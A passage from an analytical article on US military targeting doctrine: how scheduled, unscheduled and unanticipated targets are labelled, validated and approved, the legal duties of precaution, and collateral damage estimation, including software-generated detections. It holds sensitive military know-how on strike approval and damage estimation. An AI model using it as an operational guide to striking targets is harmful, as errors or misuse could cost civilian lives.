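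The argument fails for matches and rankings. A program that re-ranks the JTL can only produce targets already on it. If the program correctly matches the vehicle to the launcher from the garrison, the launcher keeps the status it had before. Even a new detection may be of a listed target that the program failed to recognise, so the lack of a match does not prove that the target has no record.

As a working rule, staff should treat a detection as unanticipated until someone has connected it to a validated entry, because the two possible mistakes are not equally serious. If staff treat a listed launcher as unanticipated, they repeat some work and may lose the chance to strike. If they treat an unknown vehicle as listed, they may assume that somebody has already checked what it is and whether forces may attack it. Losing the chance to strike can be serious when a launcher is about to fire, so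 staff who apply the rule should search the records quickly. Applying the rule does not show that the target is unanticipated, and staff should drop the label once they find the entry.

### No label before validation

A more cautious answer is that the vehicle has no label, because scheduled, on-call, unscheduled and unanticipated are all types of target. On this view, only validation makes something a target, and nobody has validated the vehicle. Doctrine gives this view some support, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff use the terms emerging, potential and candidate target for the stages before validation.

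But their definition of "target" covers entities that staff are only considering for action as well as validated ones, and they describe an unanticipated target as one that staff still have to evaluate. The label "unanticipated" therefore applies while evaluation is still going on. If it applied only after validation, staff could not use it for its main purpose, which is to mark targets that still need evaluation.

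When the program first draws a box around an object, no staff member has looked at it or considered it for action. The object may be a launcher, a crane or a shadow. At that point it is at most an emerging target, and calling it an unanticipated target would imply a judgment that nobody has made. It becomes an unanticipated target once staff decide that it is a potential target and find no validated entry for it.

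This more modest version seems right, and it affects how targets are counted. Suppose a program produces 1,000 boxes in a night, analysts reject 700 as errors or harmless objects, and staff consider the other 300 for action. If 100 of those match entries on the JTL, the night produced 200 unanticipated targets. Reporting 1,000 would count the rejected boxes as targets, and reporting 300 would include launchers that staff had already validated.

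The appendix on automation treats software as support for decisions that staff make, which suggests that a vehicle comes under consideration for action only when a person starts to decide what to do about it. One could object that software already does some of the considering if it draws a box around a vehicle and immediately ranks the aircraft that could strike it, before anyone has seen the vehicle. But a list of available aircraft is material for a decision, and the label can wait the few seconds until a person starts to make one.

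### The record and the timing decide

The remaining answer, that machine origin makes no difference to the label, fits the text best. None of the three questions that determine a target's label concerns who or what detected it. A listed launcher with a mission at 04:00 is scheduled whether a pilot, an informant or a program spots it, and nobody proposes a separate label for targets first detected by a radar warning receiver.

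A serious objection to deciding the label by list membership is that software may write to the lists. For example, a program could detect an unknown vehicle at 03:00, open a target folder a minute later, fill in the type and location, and add the vehicle to the JTL at 03:02. If the duty officer asks at 03:03 whether the vehicle is on a list, the answer is yes. No mission is assigned against it today, so the definitions appear to make it unscheduled, even though nobody knew about it four minutes earlier. The entry would show only that the software had found the vehicle, but the officer would take it as a sign that someone had validated the target.

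The answer depends on validation being a separate human act. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assign validation to a board or similar body before listing, and to operations personnel during dynamic targeting. The joint force commander is "ultimately responsible" for validating targets to the two lists and can delegate the work. The account of validation doesn't explicitly bar software from doing it. But it names people and bodies made up of people, and the appendix says automation is "not a replacement for human thinking", so the better reading is that a person has to validate targets.

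On that reading, the objection is much weaker. The JTL is a list of validated targets, so a row that a program adds to the database without validation is a mistake in the list. The vehicle is still unanticipated, even if the screen shows it as a listed target. If the program had only drafted the entry, and a board had then examined the evidence and approved it, the vehicle would be a listed target regardless of how it was nominated. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a similar sequence for strike results, in which a machine-readable version of an assessment report updates the databases automatically only after the supported command approves the report.

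A board can also approve entries with little examination. If a program sends it 300 draft entries for a one-hour meeting, the members have an average of twelve seconds for each. Every entry they approve is formally validated, so "unscheduled" would be the correct label for any approved target left out of the day's plan. But the label would be little evidence of careful examination, and the software's output would in effect determine which targets received it. The definitions do not prevent this, because they require validation but do not specify how much scrutiny it must involve.

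A subtler problem arises when a program matches new detections to list entries that came from its own earlier output. Suppose it misclassifies a fuel truck as a launcher on Monday, and a hurried board approves the entry. On Tuesday it detects the truck again and reports a match to a listed launcher. The match looks like independent confirmation but repeats the same error. To catch the error, staff would need the target folder to show who validated the entry, when, and on what evidence besides the program's own detection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already require "responsive and verifiable" procedures for adding targets to the lists and removing them, and such a record would be a natural way to meet that requirement.

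## Which approvals go with each label

At 03:00 the duty staff need to know which approvals the launcher has and which it still needs. They can work out most of this from its label, which depends on how far the launcher got through planning before the alert. A planned target passes a validation board and gets onto an approved list before execution begins. An unanticipated target has done neither, so operations staff validate it during the "target" step of dynamic targeting, under authority the JFC delegated beforehand. An unscheduled target has passed the board, but nobody has approved action against it for the current cycle.

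The table combines the Joint Chiefs of Staff's definitions with their accounts of each phase and each office's duties, because they do not list the approvals for each label. It covers targets that forces want to strike within the current cycle.

| Approval | Scheduled | On-call | Unscheduled | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Applies: a board or similar body, before listing | Applies: as for scheduled | Applies: as for scheduled | Shorter form: operations staff, in the "target" step |
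| Listing on the JTL or RTL | Applies | Applies | Applies | Does not apply, unless staff defer the strike |
| Component nomination for the period | Applies | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| JIPTL approval | Normally applies | Normally applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Review by the joint targeting coordination board | Applies if the JFC has set up a board | Applies if the JFC has set up a board | Does not apply | Does not apply |
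| Engagement decision | Applies: mostly made in advance, confirmed on the day | Applies: action planned in advance, started once staff locate the target | Shorter form: made during operations | Shorter form: made during operations, after validation |

"Does not apply" means the strike does not depend on that approval. Someone may still have nominated an unscheduled launcher for today's list without success.

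### Validation by a board or by operations staff

The JFC can delegate validation to the joint targeting coordination board, a group of senior staff and component representatives that oversees targeting across the force. The board can then approve targets for the JTL and RTL.

For an unanticipated target, operations staff apply the same tests in the "target" step and check that no other restriction prevents the strike. They have less time and usually less evidence than a board. The people who validate the target may also work near the people who want to strike it.

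The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence and rigour in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target before a strike. They consider a target fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for action. This standard is reasonable because a mobile launcher may leave while staff gather more intelligence. But the people on duty must judge how much is enough when they have the strongest reason to hurry.

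If staff recognise an emerging target as one with planned actions, they validate it again before they confirm those actions, even though it was validated before listing. The launcher may have been a sound target when the board approved it three weeks ago, but it may since have broken down, changed hands or moved next to a clinic.

Vetting is optional for planned targets as well as unanticipated ones, so a scheduled target that no intelligence agency has vetted is not missing an approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest otherwise when they write that deliberate targeting results in targets being "properly vetted and validated".

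### Nomination, the JIPTL and the coordination board

Components nominate listed targets mainly when the targets are outside their own areas or beyond the reach of their own forces, and they send these nominations to the air component for it to strike. If the army's artillery can hit a depot inside the army's area, the land component might plan that strike without competing for a place on the JIPTL. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not say so outright, so the table has "normally" for JIPTL approval.

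Approval of the JIPTL covers one period, and even within that period a place above the cut line does not guarantee a strike. A second common mistake is to treat this approval as permission for every later strike on the targets the list ranks.

A failed attack does not automatically lead to another. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that after a confirmed miss, a further attack "may be authorized" depending on the target's priority and the weapons available. If the launcher was tenth on Monday's list and survived, staff would ordinarily need to put it on a later list or make a new decision through dynamic targeting.

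The coordination board reviews the list before the JFC approves it, or approves the list itself if the JFC has delegated that power. The JFC decides whether to have a board and normally appoints a deputy, the director of operations or a component commander to chair it. The model agenda starts with progress over the past 24 hours and the JFC's intent for the next 72, then covers the components' plans for the coming day, and ends with the JIPTL. Members take a broad view of priorities and are supposed to stay out of tactical decisions. A board's review of the list is therefore weak evidence that its members discussed a particular launcher on it.

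The board deals with future operations, so it has no part in deciding what to do about a vehicle that appears at 03:00. It may still have shaped the response in advance, since its members can discuss priorities for dynamic targeting when they review the next day's plan.

Fleeting targets need a different route because the normal air tasking cycle is too slow for them. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at least five air tasking orders are usually in progress at once. Staff are assessing one, carrying out today's, producing tomorrow's, choosing targets for the day after tomorrow and working out objectives for the period beyond that. A launcher that enters the normal process at 03:00 today would ordinarily be considered for the order two days away. That delay may be acceptable for a fuel depot, but a launcher that moves every few hours will probably be somewhere else by then.

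### The engagement decision

All four types of target require a decision to engage. Commanders have made most of that decision for planned targets before the day begins, but they have yet to make it for targets of opportunity.

For this last decision, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require approval that follows the guidance of the JFC and the component commander, but they do not specify the approver's rank. Changes on the day normally go through the director of operations, and component commanders can usually make the changes that current conditions require. Joint Staff J7's *Integration and Synchronization of Joint Fires* (2018), written by trainers who observe joint headquarters, recommends that the chief of operations decide and direct dynamic targeting while a separate fires staff handles targeting for future operations. The paper does not represent official policy.

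Suppose the launcher is unscheduled and the nearest suitable aircraft is on its way to a bridge. The director of the operations centre compares the two targets and recommends whether to give up the strike on the bridge. If the aircraft is under the air component's tactical control, the air component commander can redirect it and must notify the other components. If it is flying in direct support of ground troops, the land commander has to agree first. This consent protects the troops who would lose air cover, but it adds no further check on whether the vehicle is really a launcher.

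The approval can be shorter still if the system that detects and identifies an emerging target can also engage it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the remaining steps may then involve a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Their example is an aircraft with both sensors and weapons, which may be able to complete every step from finding the target to assessing the strike.

Under this passage, an armed drone with recognition software needs someone's approval to attack a target it identifies. "Abbreviated" describes an approval that still takes place, and validation remains part of the "target" step. The shorter process also depends on the platform, so it would not be justified just because the vehicle was unanticipated. The Joint Chiefs do not say which parts of the coordination can be left out, so staff have to rely on the commander's guidance for the operation.

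### Restrictions that apply under every label

A restriction on a listed target stays in force however the strike comes about. If the RTL entry for the launcher prohibits cluster munitions, the prohibition applies to both a scheduled strike at 04:00 and an unscheduled one at 03:10, and the duty officer can't waive it on grounds of urgency.

An unanticipated target is not on the RTL, so it has no entry of this kind. Staff must still look for restrictions from its surroundings, such as the boundary of another component's area or a fire support coordination measure, which governs where and how forces may fire. But if staff fail to match a detection to its target folder, they may strike a restricted target without knowing it is restricted.

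The no-strike list also applies to all four types. If the launcher is parked beside a listed hospital, the commander has to consider the effect on the hospital whatever the launcher's label. If forces want to strike the listed object itself, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require a request to remove it from the list before anyone can lawfully authorise the strike. Removal in the next cycle may come too late to be useful, but dynamic targeting provides no exemption.

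### Referral to the Secretary of Defense or the President

Some strikes on sensitive targets need approval from outside the military chain below the Secretary of Defense. They go through the sensitive target approval and review (STAR) process, which has its own instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

A combatant commander, who heads one of the major US commands, normally sets out the criteria in plans, orders or the rules of engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff name four kinds of concern:

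- a high probability of collateral damage
- harmful political or diplomatic consequences, for example because the target is close to a neighbouring state
- environmental harm, such as contaminated water or the release of a chemical or radioactive hazard
- a hostile public reaction, locally or abroad

Expected collateral damage triggers the STAR process when the level of concern exceeds the command's criteria. The director of operations starts and coordinates the process, and the case goes to the Secretary or the President. The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate provides targeting expertise during the review. The public text gives no casualty threshold, and the Joint Chiefs say that a decision to authorise a strike or send it higher will not rest on numbers alone. People still have to judge what the estimate from the CDE procedure means.

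Sensitivity depends on the planned action as well as the object. Suppose the expected harm from the launcher strike would exceed the criteria with a large bomb but not with a smaller weapon. Staff could choose the smaller weapon and, if there were no other concern, avoid the referral. This would not work for a launcher whose destruction could draw a neighbouring state into the war, since the diplomatic consequences would be much the same with either weapon.

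The referral applies to both scheduled and unanticipated targets, but the time available differs greatly. Staff can seek approval for a scheduled strike days ahead. If the target is a vehicle that may leave in ten minutes, they may have to find a less harmful way to strike it, keep watching it or let it go. The joint publication describes no shortened STAR process for such cases.

Only the President or a designated successor can approve the use of nuclear weapons, whether or not staff planned for the target.

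### Why only the JFC may validate a time-sensitive target

Component commanders can nominate targets as TSTs, but only the JFC may validate a target or set of targets as one. The reason, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is that the JFC has "assessed and accepted the higher risk". That risk may fall on civilians, on friendly forces or on the missions whose aircraft are diverted. An air commander might be right about the danger from a launcher but badly placed to decide that the land force should give up its support that night. The JFC can make that decision because the JFC commands all the components.

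A component commander whose nomination fails can still call the target component-critical and ask other components for help. However, the JFC will not have accepted extra risk in advance for that target, and it will not have the same claim on other components' forces.

The JFC can validate a set of launchers as TSTs in advance, so the duty staff may only have to establish that a particular launcher belongs to the set. They must still carry out the ordinary validation and obtain an engagement decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving authority to plan and carry out the engagement to the command post with the best information and direct communications with the crew. A relatively junior officer could therefore order a strike on a TST that only the JFC could have designated.

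TST status does not remove the need for referral either. The Joint Chiefs' example of a target that is both time-sensitive and sensitive is a ballistic missile site where the expected collateral damage exceeds the permitted criteria. The JFC's validation makes the site urgent, but the strike must still be referred to the Secretary or the President.

Joint doctrine distinguishes time-sensitive targets (TSTs) from dynamic targets, but press accounts can conflate them. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) describes a time-sensitive mission as "also known as a dynamic target". A reader who equates the two would wrongly conclude that the JFC has to validate every target of opportunity as a TST.

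### How delegation changes the approver

The label determines which kinds of approval a strike needs, but the joint force commander's delegations and the rules of engagement determine who gives them. Two operations can therefore use the same label but require approval at very different ranks.

In the US-led campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, for example, the commander of US Central Command originally decided how much risk was acceptable in any strike that could cause civilian casualties. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that Colonel Steve Warren, a military spokesman in Baghdad, confirmed in April 2016 that this authority had moved down to the commander of the task force running the campaign or his deputy. Warren called the change "incremental".

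The authority sometimes went lower still. According to Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016), the final decision was made by either the task force commander, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, or lower-ranking officers, depending at least partly on the number of civilians at risk. Warren said the change was meant to save time, because staff no longer had to send requests to Tampa, and he denied that it would mean more civilian casualties. He was predicting the effects of a policy he was defending, so his denial is not evidence of what happened afterwards.

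In that campaign, the same unscheduled launcher with a few civilians nearby would have had the same label shortly before and shortly after the change. Before the change, a request to strike it would have gone to Florida, but afterwards an officer in the theatre could have decided it. The delegation concerned the risk to civilians, so it could affect a planned strike as well as a dynamic one.

Joint Staff J7's trainers generally favour delegation. They argue that commanders should give clear guidance and leave the detailed work to subordinates, since a headquarters that tried to synchronise every action would slow or even paralyse its units. One operations director they quote warns that centralised target development can "miss opportunities best seen by subordinates". They draw on the same campaign, in which the task force made subordinates responsible for particular operations and gave them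 access to other commands' capabilities, such as cyber.

The argument is strong where the main constraint is speed or local knowledge, but weaker where one mistake could damage the whole campaign. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that misidentifying a target at the tactical level can cause civilian casualties, feed enemy propaganda and weaken a coalition. A commander can delegate approval of ordinary strikes and keep approval of riskier ones, which is roughly how the 2016 levels appear to have worked. Someone reading a strike record therefore can't tell from "dynamic" or "unscheduled" who approved the strike without knowing the delegation rules in force on that date.

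### Self-defence as a separate route

Forces under attack do not have to take their attacker through the targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give no procedure for self-defence in the joint publication and refer readers to the Standing Rules of Engagement, a separate instruction with basic policies for US commanders in operations abroad. Under the general US position, a commander may respond with force to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent without first obtaining approval for a planned strike, but the law of war still applies.

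If the launcher's crew fired on a US patrol at 03:05, the patrol could respond without anyone checking whether the launcher was on the JTL. If the launcher escaped and staff began searching for it the next day, the case for self-defence would be much weaker. The staff would ordinarily have to validate the launcher and obtain an engagement decision, as for any other target.

A strike does not count as self-defence just because the target is dangerous. The Joint Chiefs include time-sensitive targets (TSTs) in the targeting process even though a TST may pose an immediate threat to friendly forces, or be about to. A program's detection of a launcher would not normally make a strike self-defence either, because recognising a type of vehicle does not show that its crew is attacking or about to attack.

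Some strikes could be approved by either route. Military Times gives a militant firing a machine gun at Iraqi troops from a rooftop in Ramadi as an example of a legitimate dynamic target. If the rules of engagement allowed US forces to defend Iraqi partners, a strike on him might also qualify as defence of those troops. A record that described the strike only as "dynamic" would not show whether someone had validated the gunman as a target or authorised an immediate response to his fire.

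## Legal review and collateral damage estimation under each label

An officer with authority to approve a strike on the launcher must still decide whether the strike would be lawful. The law of war imposes duties on whoever plans or orders an attack, and command policy may also require a lawyer to review the case first. Staff must separately estimate the risk to civilians using the collateral damage estimation (CDE) procedure.

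Legal review, collateral damage estimation (CDE) and compliance with the law of war are separate requirements, and a strike can meet one and fail another. A lawyer's approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strike to be lawful. The CDE procedure comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all US commands. Commanders must apply the procedure when they weigh civilian harm against military need, but it does not change their obligations under the law of war.

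### The duties and the word "feasible"

The best-known statement of the duties is article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and they must take all feasible precautions, when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

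The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. In its *Law of War Manual*, first issued in 2015 and revised in 2023, the Defense Department nevertheless accepts the duty to take feasible precautions and the rule of proportionality. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a commentary by Hudson (2026) for Foreign Policy in Focus, traces the duties to verify targets and cancel unlawful attacks to customary law, which can bind states that have not joined a treaty.

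A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The Defense Department treats this as a standard of reasonableness. The duty officer at 03:00 should order another pass by the drone if the launcher is parked with its crew asleep, because another pass has almost no downside, but need not order one if the launcher would probably fire in the meantime.

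All of these duties apply whether or not staff had planned to strike the target. Staff who scheduled a strike on the launcher for 04:00 may have had three weeks to study it, while staff who have just discovered an unknown vehicle may have eight minutes. Both groups must do what is feasible to verify the target, but far more is feasible in three weeks.

The label is only a rough guide to how much time is available. A fuel depot does not move, so staff may have days to examine one even if it was unanticipated. In a scheduled strike, the crew may have seconds to react when a bus drives into view. Judging which precautions were feasible therefore requires knowing how long the opportunity to strike would have lasted, which the label "unanticipated" does not indicate.

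A shortage of time also affects only some legal duties. Verification and precautions are required only as far as feasible, but the ban on attacking civilians and the rule of proportionality are not qualified in this way. If the eight minutes run out and staff still have no reasonable basis for thinking the vehicle is a launcher, the lack of time does not entitle them to strike it. The 2023 revision of the manual explicitly requires commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective.

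### When the force shortens its own time

Suppose the program flags the vehicle at 03:00 and the interface lets the duty officer order a strike at 03:02. Could the officer argue that further checks were not feasible because the process took two minutes?

This argument has some merit. The law judges people on the circumstances they faced and the information they had at the time, and a person can check only so much in two minutes. Speed also has military value, since a launcher that survives until 03:10 may already have fired.

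But the duties bind those who plan an attack as well as those who order it. Planners decide how many analysts are on shift, which checks the interface requires and how long a case can wait. If the launcher will stay where it is until dawn, the enemy's actions don't prevent a ten-minute check. The two-minute limit comes from the force's own procedure, and waiting is a feasible precaution.

The better view is that a force can rely on lack of time to omit a check only if it would lose something specific by waiting. A launcher raising its missile easily meets this test. A general wish to keep up the tempo does not, because every check takes time and the same reason would justify omitting any of them. Tempo can sometimes be a specific advantage, for example if forces must disable air defences before aircraft arrive at 03:30. Planners can then identify what they would lose by delaying and weigh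 it against the risk to civilians.

The problem is harder when software produces more cases than people can examine. Suppose a program produces 60 detections an hour and a proper check takes ten minutes. Two analysts can check 12 an hour. The law does not require a force to have unlimited analysts, but the shortage does not make the other 48 cases urgent. Staff could check the vehicles that are about to move and leave the rest until someone is free. If the commander instead orders the analysts to clear all 60 each hour, each case gets two minutes. The commander might then have failed to do everything feasible by setting that pace, even if the analysts did everything feasible in the time they had.

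This reasoning clearly covers instructions for the night shift, but how far back it extends is unsettled. Article 57 does not specify whether a decision two years earlier to buy more sensors and train fewer analysts counts as planning an attack.

Software can also give staff more time. If the launcher will leave at 03:30 and a person would not have noticed it until 03:20, detecting it at 03:00 gives the staff thirty minutes instead of ten. They should use the added time for checks that would otherwise have been impossible. Hudson accepts that better data and faster analysis could in principle make attacks more precise, but objects that a person who sees only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgment. His objection is strong against using the extra twenty minutes to strike sooner, but weak against the earlier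 detection itself.

### When a lawyer sees the target

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders when necessary, but it does not require a lawyer to approve each attack. Any such requirement comes from a command's own orders or policy, such as a rule that a lawyer must review any strike within a certain distance of a school.

The staff judge advocate is the JFC's senior legal adviser. The Joint Chiefs of Staff task this officer with advising the commander and staff on the law of war, other international and domestic law, agreements with host nations, the rules of engagement, and legal issues in "joint target recommendations and decisions". The commander remains responsible for the decision.

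This description of the role covers all targeting and does not set a separate review for each label. When a lawyer is likely to see a target therefore depends on how the target reaches the commander:

- **Scheduled:** A lawyer can examine the launcher's folder before validation, when the board considers compliance with the law of war, and again when staff present the plan for the strike. There may be time to ask for more evidence.
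- **On-call:** The lawyer can review the planned action but not the exact place. The advice may therefore take the form of a condition, such as striking the launcher only outside villages.
- **Unscheduled:** The launcher has passed validation, so a lawyer may have considered whether it is a military objective. Nobody has necessarily considered a strike on it tonight, beside whatever is near it now.
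- **Unanticipated:** The first opportunity comes after the detection, most naturally when operations staff validate the vehicle. A lawyer on duty in the operations centre might have a few minutes.

If no lawyer is available to advise on the unanticipated vehicle, legal advice can still influence the decision through rules that lawyers helped to write beforehand, such as a rule against striking near refugee camps. But the officer has to notice that the rule applies, and nobody with legal training may be there to point out an exception.

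Legal review also offers limited protection against misidentified targets, which cause most collateral damage incidents, according to a footnote in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction. A lawyer can confirm that an enemy missile launcher is a lawful target, but is no better than an analyst at telling a launcher from a crane in a drone video. When a program nominates the target, the lawyer may help most by asking what evidence besides the program's output supports the identification.

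### The same standard with less detail

Civilians who live near an unanticipated launcher have the same legal protection as those who live near a scheduled one. This is the main reason to apply target development standards to dynamic as well as deliberate targeting. If the standards applied only to deliberate targeting, a force could avoid them by leaving targets out of its plan.

For dynamic targeting, a target is fully developed once staff have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. In their general account of target development, however, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also require staff to complete three stages of work (basic, intermediate and advanced). The sensible reading is that staff who are short of time may leave out detail that serves efficiency, but not detail they need for a lawful decision.

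Much of the detail in a full target folder helps the commander choose the best target. Analysts estimate how long the enemy would need to restore a target's function, how much spare capacity the enemy has and how much a larger system depends on the target. A duty officer can lawfully strike a launcher without knowing how quickly the enemy could replace it, but needs good reason to believe that it is a launcher, that it belongs to the enemy and that the expected harm to people nearby would not be excessive.

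### The five levels of collateral damage estimation

The 2015 instruction, CJCSI 3160.01B, is the latest known public text of the procedure. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reports that combatant commands use a later, classified version, CJCSI 3160.01C, so details of the 2015 text may be out of date.

In that text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the procedure to five questions for any target:

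1. Has someone positively identified it?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties are likely?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

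Staff answer them by working through up to five levels of analysis. At each of the first four levels, they look up a collateral effects radius in a reference table and use it to draw a hazard area around the target. The radius is the distance within which a weapon poses more than an accepted level of risk. If the area contains no civilian or protected objects, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. If it does, the estimate is "high" and they go to the next level, which usually has a smaller radius and more restrictions on the attack.

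| Level | What it adds | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | A check of the target and its surroundings, using one radius for almost every non-nuclear weapon | Less than a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds |
| 2. General analysis | A radius for precision-guided weapons | As for level 1 |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Radii for particular weapons, including unguided bombs and artillery | As for level 1 |
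| 4. Refined analysis | Restrictions on how the weapon detonates, and a focus on damage to buildings | Less than 1 per cent structural damage from blast |
| 5. Casualty analysis | An estimate of the number of civilian casualties | Compared with a limit in the rules of engagement |

The 10 per cent figure refers to a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. At level 4 the measure changes because analysts assume civilians are indoors, where collapsing walls and debris are the main danger. Bombs must then explode inside the target building or below ground, so that the structure or the earth absorbs the fragments.

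Suppose an occupied house is 150 metres from the launcher. The real hazard radii are in restricted tables, so this example uses invented ones: 800 metres at level 1, 300 metres for guided weapons at level 2, and 120 metres for a small guided bomb at level 3. The house is inside the first two hazard areas but outside the third, so the estimate is low at level 3. The strike may go ahead on collateral damage grounds if the aircraft uses that bomb under the conditions in the table.

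The Joint Chiefs of Staff call level 1 the most important and complex step. Staff first positively identify the target, then outline it and confirm that it is a valid military target, and only then consider its surroundings. They must stop if they lack either the identification or the confirmation. A program that draws a circle around an unverified yellow box has calculated a distance, but level 1 is still incomplete. An analyst without imagery less than 90 days old must also tell the commander about the extra risk.

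The radius includes an allowance for error as well as the weapon's effects. Staff combine two errors, each stated as a distance that they expect to cover 90 per cent of cases:

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

If the delivery error is 6 metres and the location error is 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres. If a hurried detection gives a location error of 30 metres instead, the total rises to about 31 metres, and a more accurate bomb would hardly reduce it. A precise weapon only partly compensates for poor coordinates, whether a person or a program supplied them.

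At higher levels, the restrictions that protect civilians may make the weapon less effective or put the crew in more danger. A bomb that explodes underground, for example, might fail to disable the launcher. Staff can also move the aim point, use buildings or terrain as shielding, or recommend a direction of attack that sends most of the fragments away from the house. If that direction would take the aircraft over enemy air defences, the crew may have to forgo it, use another method or abort the mission.

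### When staff must estimate casualties

A strike with a low estimate at any of the first four levels normally has no casualty figure, even though people may still be hurt. A missing figure in a strike record is therefore not evidence that staff skipped a step.

Staff need a level 5 estimate when they cannot reduce the effects on nearby civilian objects enough at the lower levels. Some targets require one regardless of the surroundings. If a facility has both military and civilian uses, staff must estimate casualties and count everyone inside as a civilian. They must also make a level 5 estimate if the target itself could release a chemical, biological or radioactive plume, or cause serious harm to health or the environment. If a neighbouring facility poses the hazard, they need the estimate only if they cannot keep the weapon's effects away from it.

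Staff estimate collateral damage using population density tables and factors for each class of weapon. The estimate includes people whom the enemy is using as human shields without their consent or knowledge. If it is unclear whether shields are there voluntarily, staff must treat them as protected.

The largest gaps in the collateral damage estimation method affect mobile targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude secondary explosions and civilians whose presence staff cannot reasonably predict, such as passing drivers and pedestrians. A launcher on a public road with a fuelled missile presents both risks, so an estimate of zero casualties could be correct under the procedure and still leave out the people in most danger. The commander has to consider these risks separately.

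Under the 2015 text, a strike was "CDE 5-High" if estimated casualties exceeded the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value, a limit in the operation's rules of engagement. Such a strike was automatically sensitive and needed referral. Defense Daily calls this value "former", so the definition has presumably changed.

Whether the cutoff value protected civilians is disputed. Sarah Holewinski, Washington director of Human Rights Watch and a former human rights adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a value nothing forces commanders to discuss how much harm is acceptable. But a numerical limit is only as reliable as the estimates that staff compare with it. According to Defense Daily, confidence in the measure fell because the United States apparently did not check its estimates against actual casualties. Lewis, a critic quoted there, says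 that predicted and actual damage differ, and rejects the claim that compiling statistics on the tools' accuracy would be impractical. The Defense Department replies that it routinely updates the procedure with analysis of weapons and strikes.

Both criticisms can be right. A limit may prompt useful discussion even when the number is unreliable, but commanders who do not know how often the estimates are wrong cannot tell how much protection the limit provides.

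### Estimates during dynamic targeting

No label exempts a target from collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff designed the procedure so that a trained analyst can produce an estimate quickly. They also write that the procedure should not prevent commanders from responding to targets of opportunity, or be the sole reason for delaying fire on a lawful target.

The passage is better read as a warning against treating an unfinished worksheet as a ban on firing than as permission to skip the estimate whenever it would cause delay. The instruction leaves the law of war unchanged, so if a short delay is a feasible precaution, the commander may have a legal duty to accept it.

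Dynamic targeting allows a shorter form of collateral damage estimation, called field CDE. A certified analyst in an operations centre normally prepares a formal estimate, but a field estimate comes from an aircrew, a forward observer or a joint terminal attack controller (who directs aircraft onto targets near friendly troops). It is usually spoken, though someone should record it for later review. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that may add risk. Combatant commanders decide who may use it and should make sure the approval chain includes a certified analyst. Level 4 is typically not available, so a crew that cannot reach a low estimate by level 3 would normally have to pass the case to someone else or hold fire.

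Full exemptions from CDE depend on the weapon. CDE is not required for direct fire from ground weapons such as tank guns and heavy machine guns, or from aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres. The main danger from these weapons is where the rounds land rather than each round's explosive effect. A scheduled attack with an aircraft's cannon can be exempt, while an unanticipated attack with a guided bomb is not. The procedure also does not limit self-defence. The law of war still applies in all these cases.

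The label does affect how much of the estimate staff complete beforehand. For a scheduled strike, they should have an estimate for each planned weapon. For an on-call target, they may know the weapon but not the location, so part of the estimate has to wait until they locate the target. An unscheduled target could have no detailed estimate, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve the most precise work on weapons for targets on the nomination lists and the JIPTL. Even if the launcher is on the joint target list, staff may not have estimated the harm from striking it. For an unanticipated vehicle, they have to start the estimate from the beginning.

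If the launcher is moving, what matters is its distance when the weapon explodes. A launcher moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 300 metres during a 30-second weapon flight, so the estimate could go from low to high between the officer's order and the bomb's arrival. Staff can instead draw the radius around each house along the road and strike only while they are reasonably confident that the launcher will be outside all of the circles. Software that tracks the vehicle and predicts its route could help if it also shows how uncertain the prediction is.

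### Numbers and the decision to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out basing a strike decision solely on a "mechanistic or numeric process", so the collateral damage estimation procedure alone does not determine whether to strike.

Proportionality compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, and CDE gives some information about the harm but none about the advantage. Suppose staff estimate that a strike on the launcher would kill two civilians. If the launcher is about to fire at a crowded base, the commander might reasonably conclude that the harm would not be excessive. If it has broken down and its crew has left, the same two deaths could be excessive. A program that approved every strike below a fixed casualty figure would treat both cases alike.

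A collateral damage estimate (CDE) does not authorise a strike or by itself make one unlawful, though a high estimate may mean that a more senior person has to decide. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts and commanders not to treat CDE values as "ground truth", and require analysts to disclose the assumptions and uncertainties behind the techniques they used to reduce the harm. A screen that shows only "CDE low" omits those assumptions and uncertainties, which the commander should have.

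### Changes in 2025 and 2026

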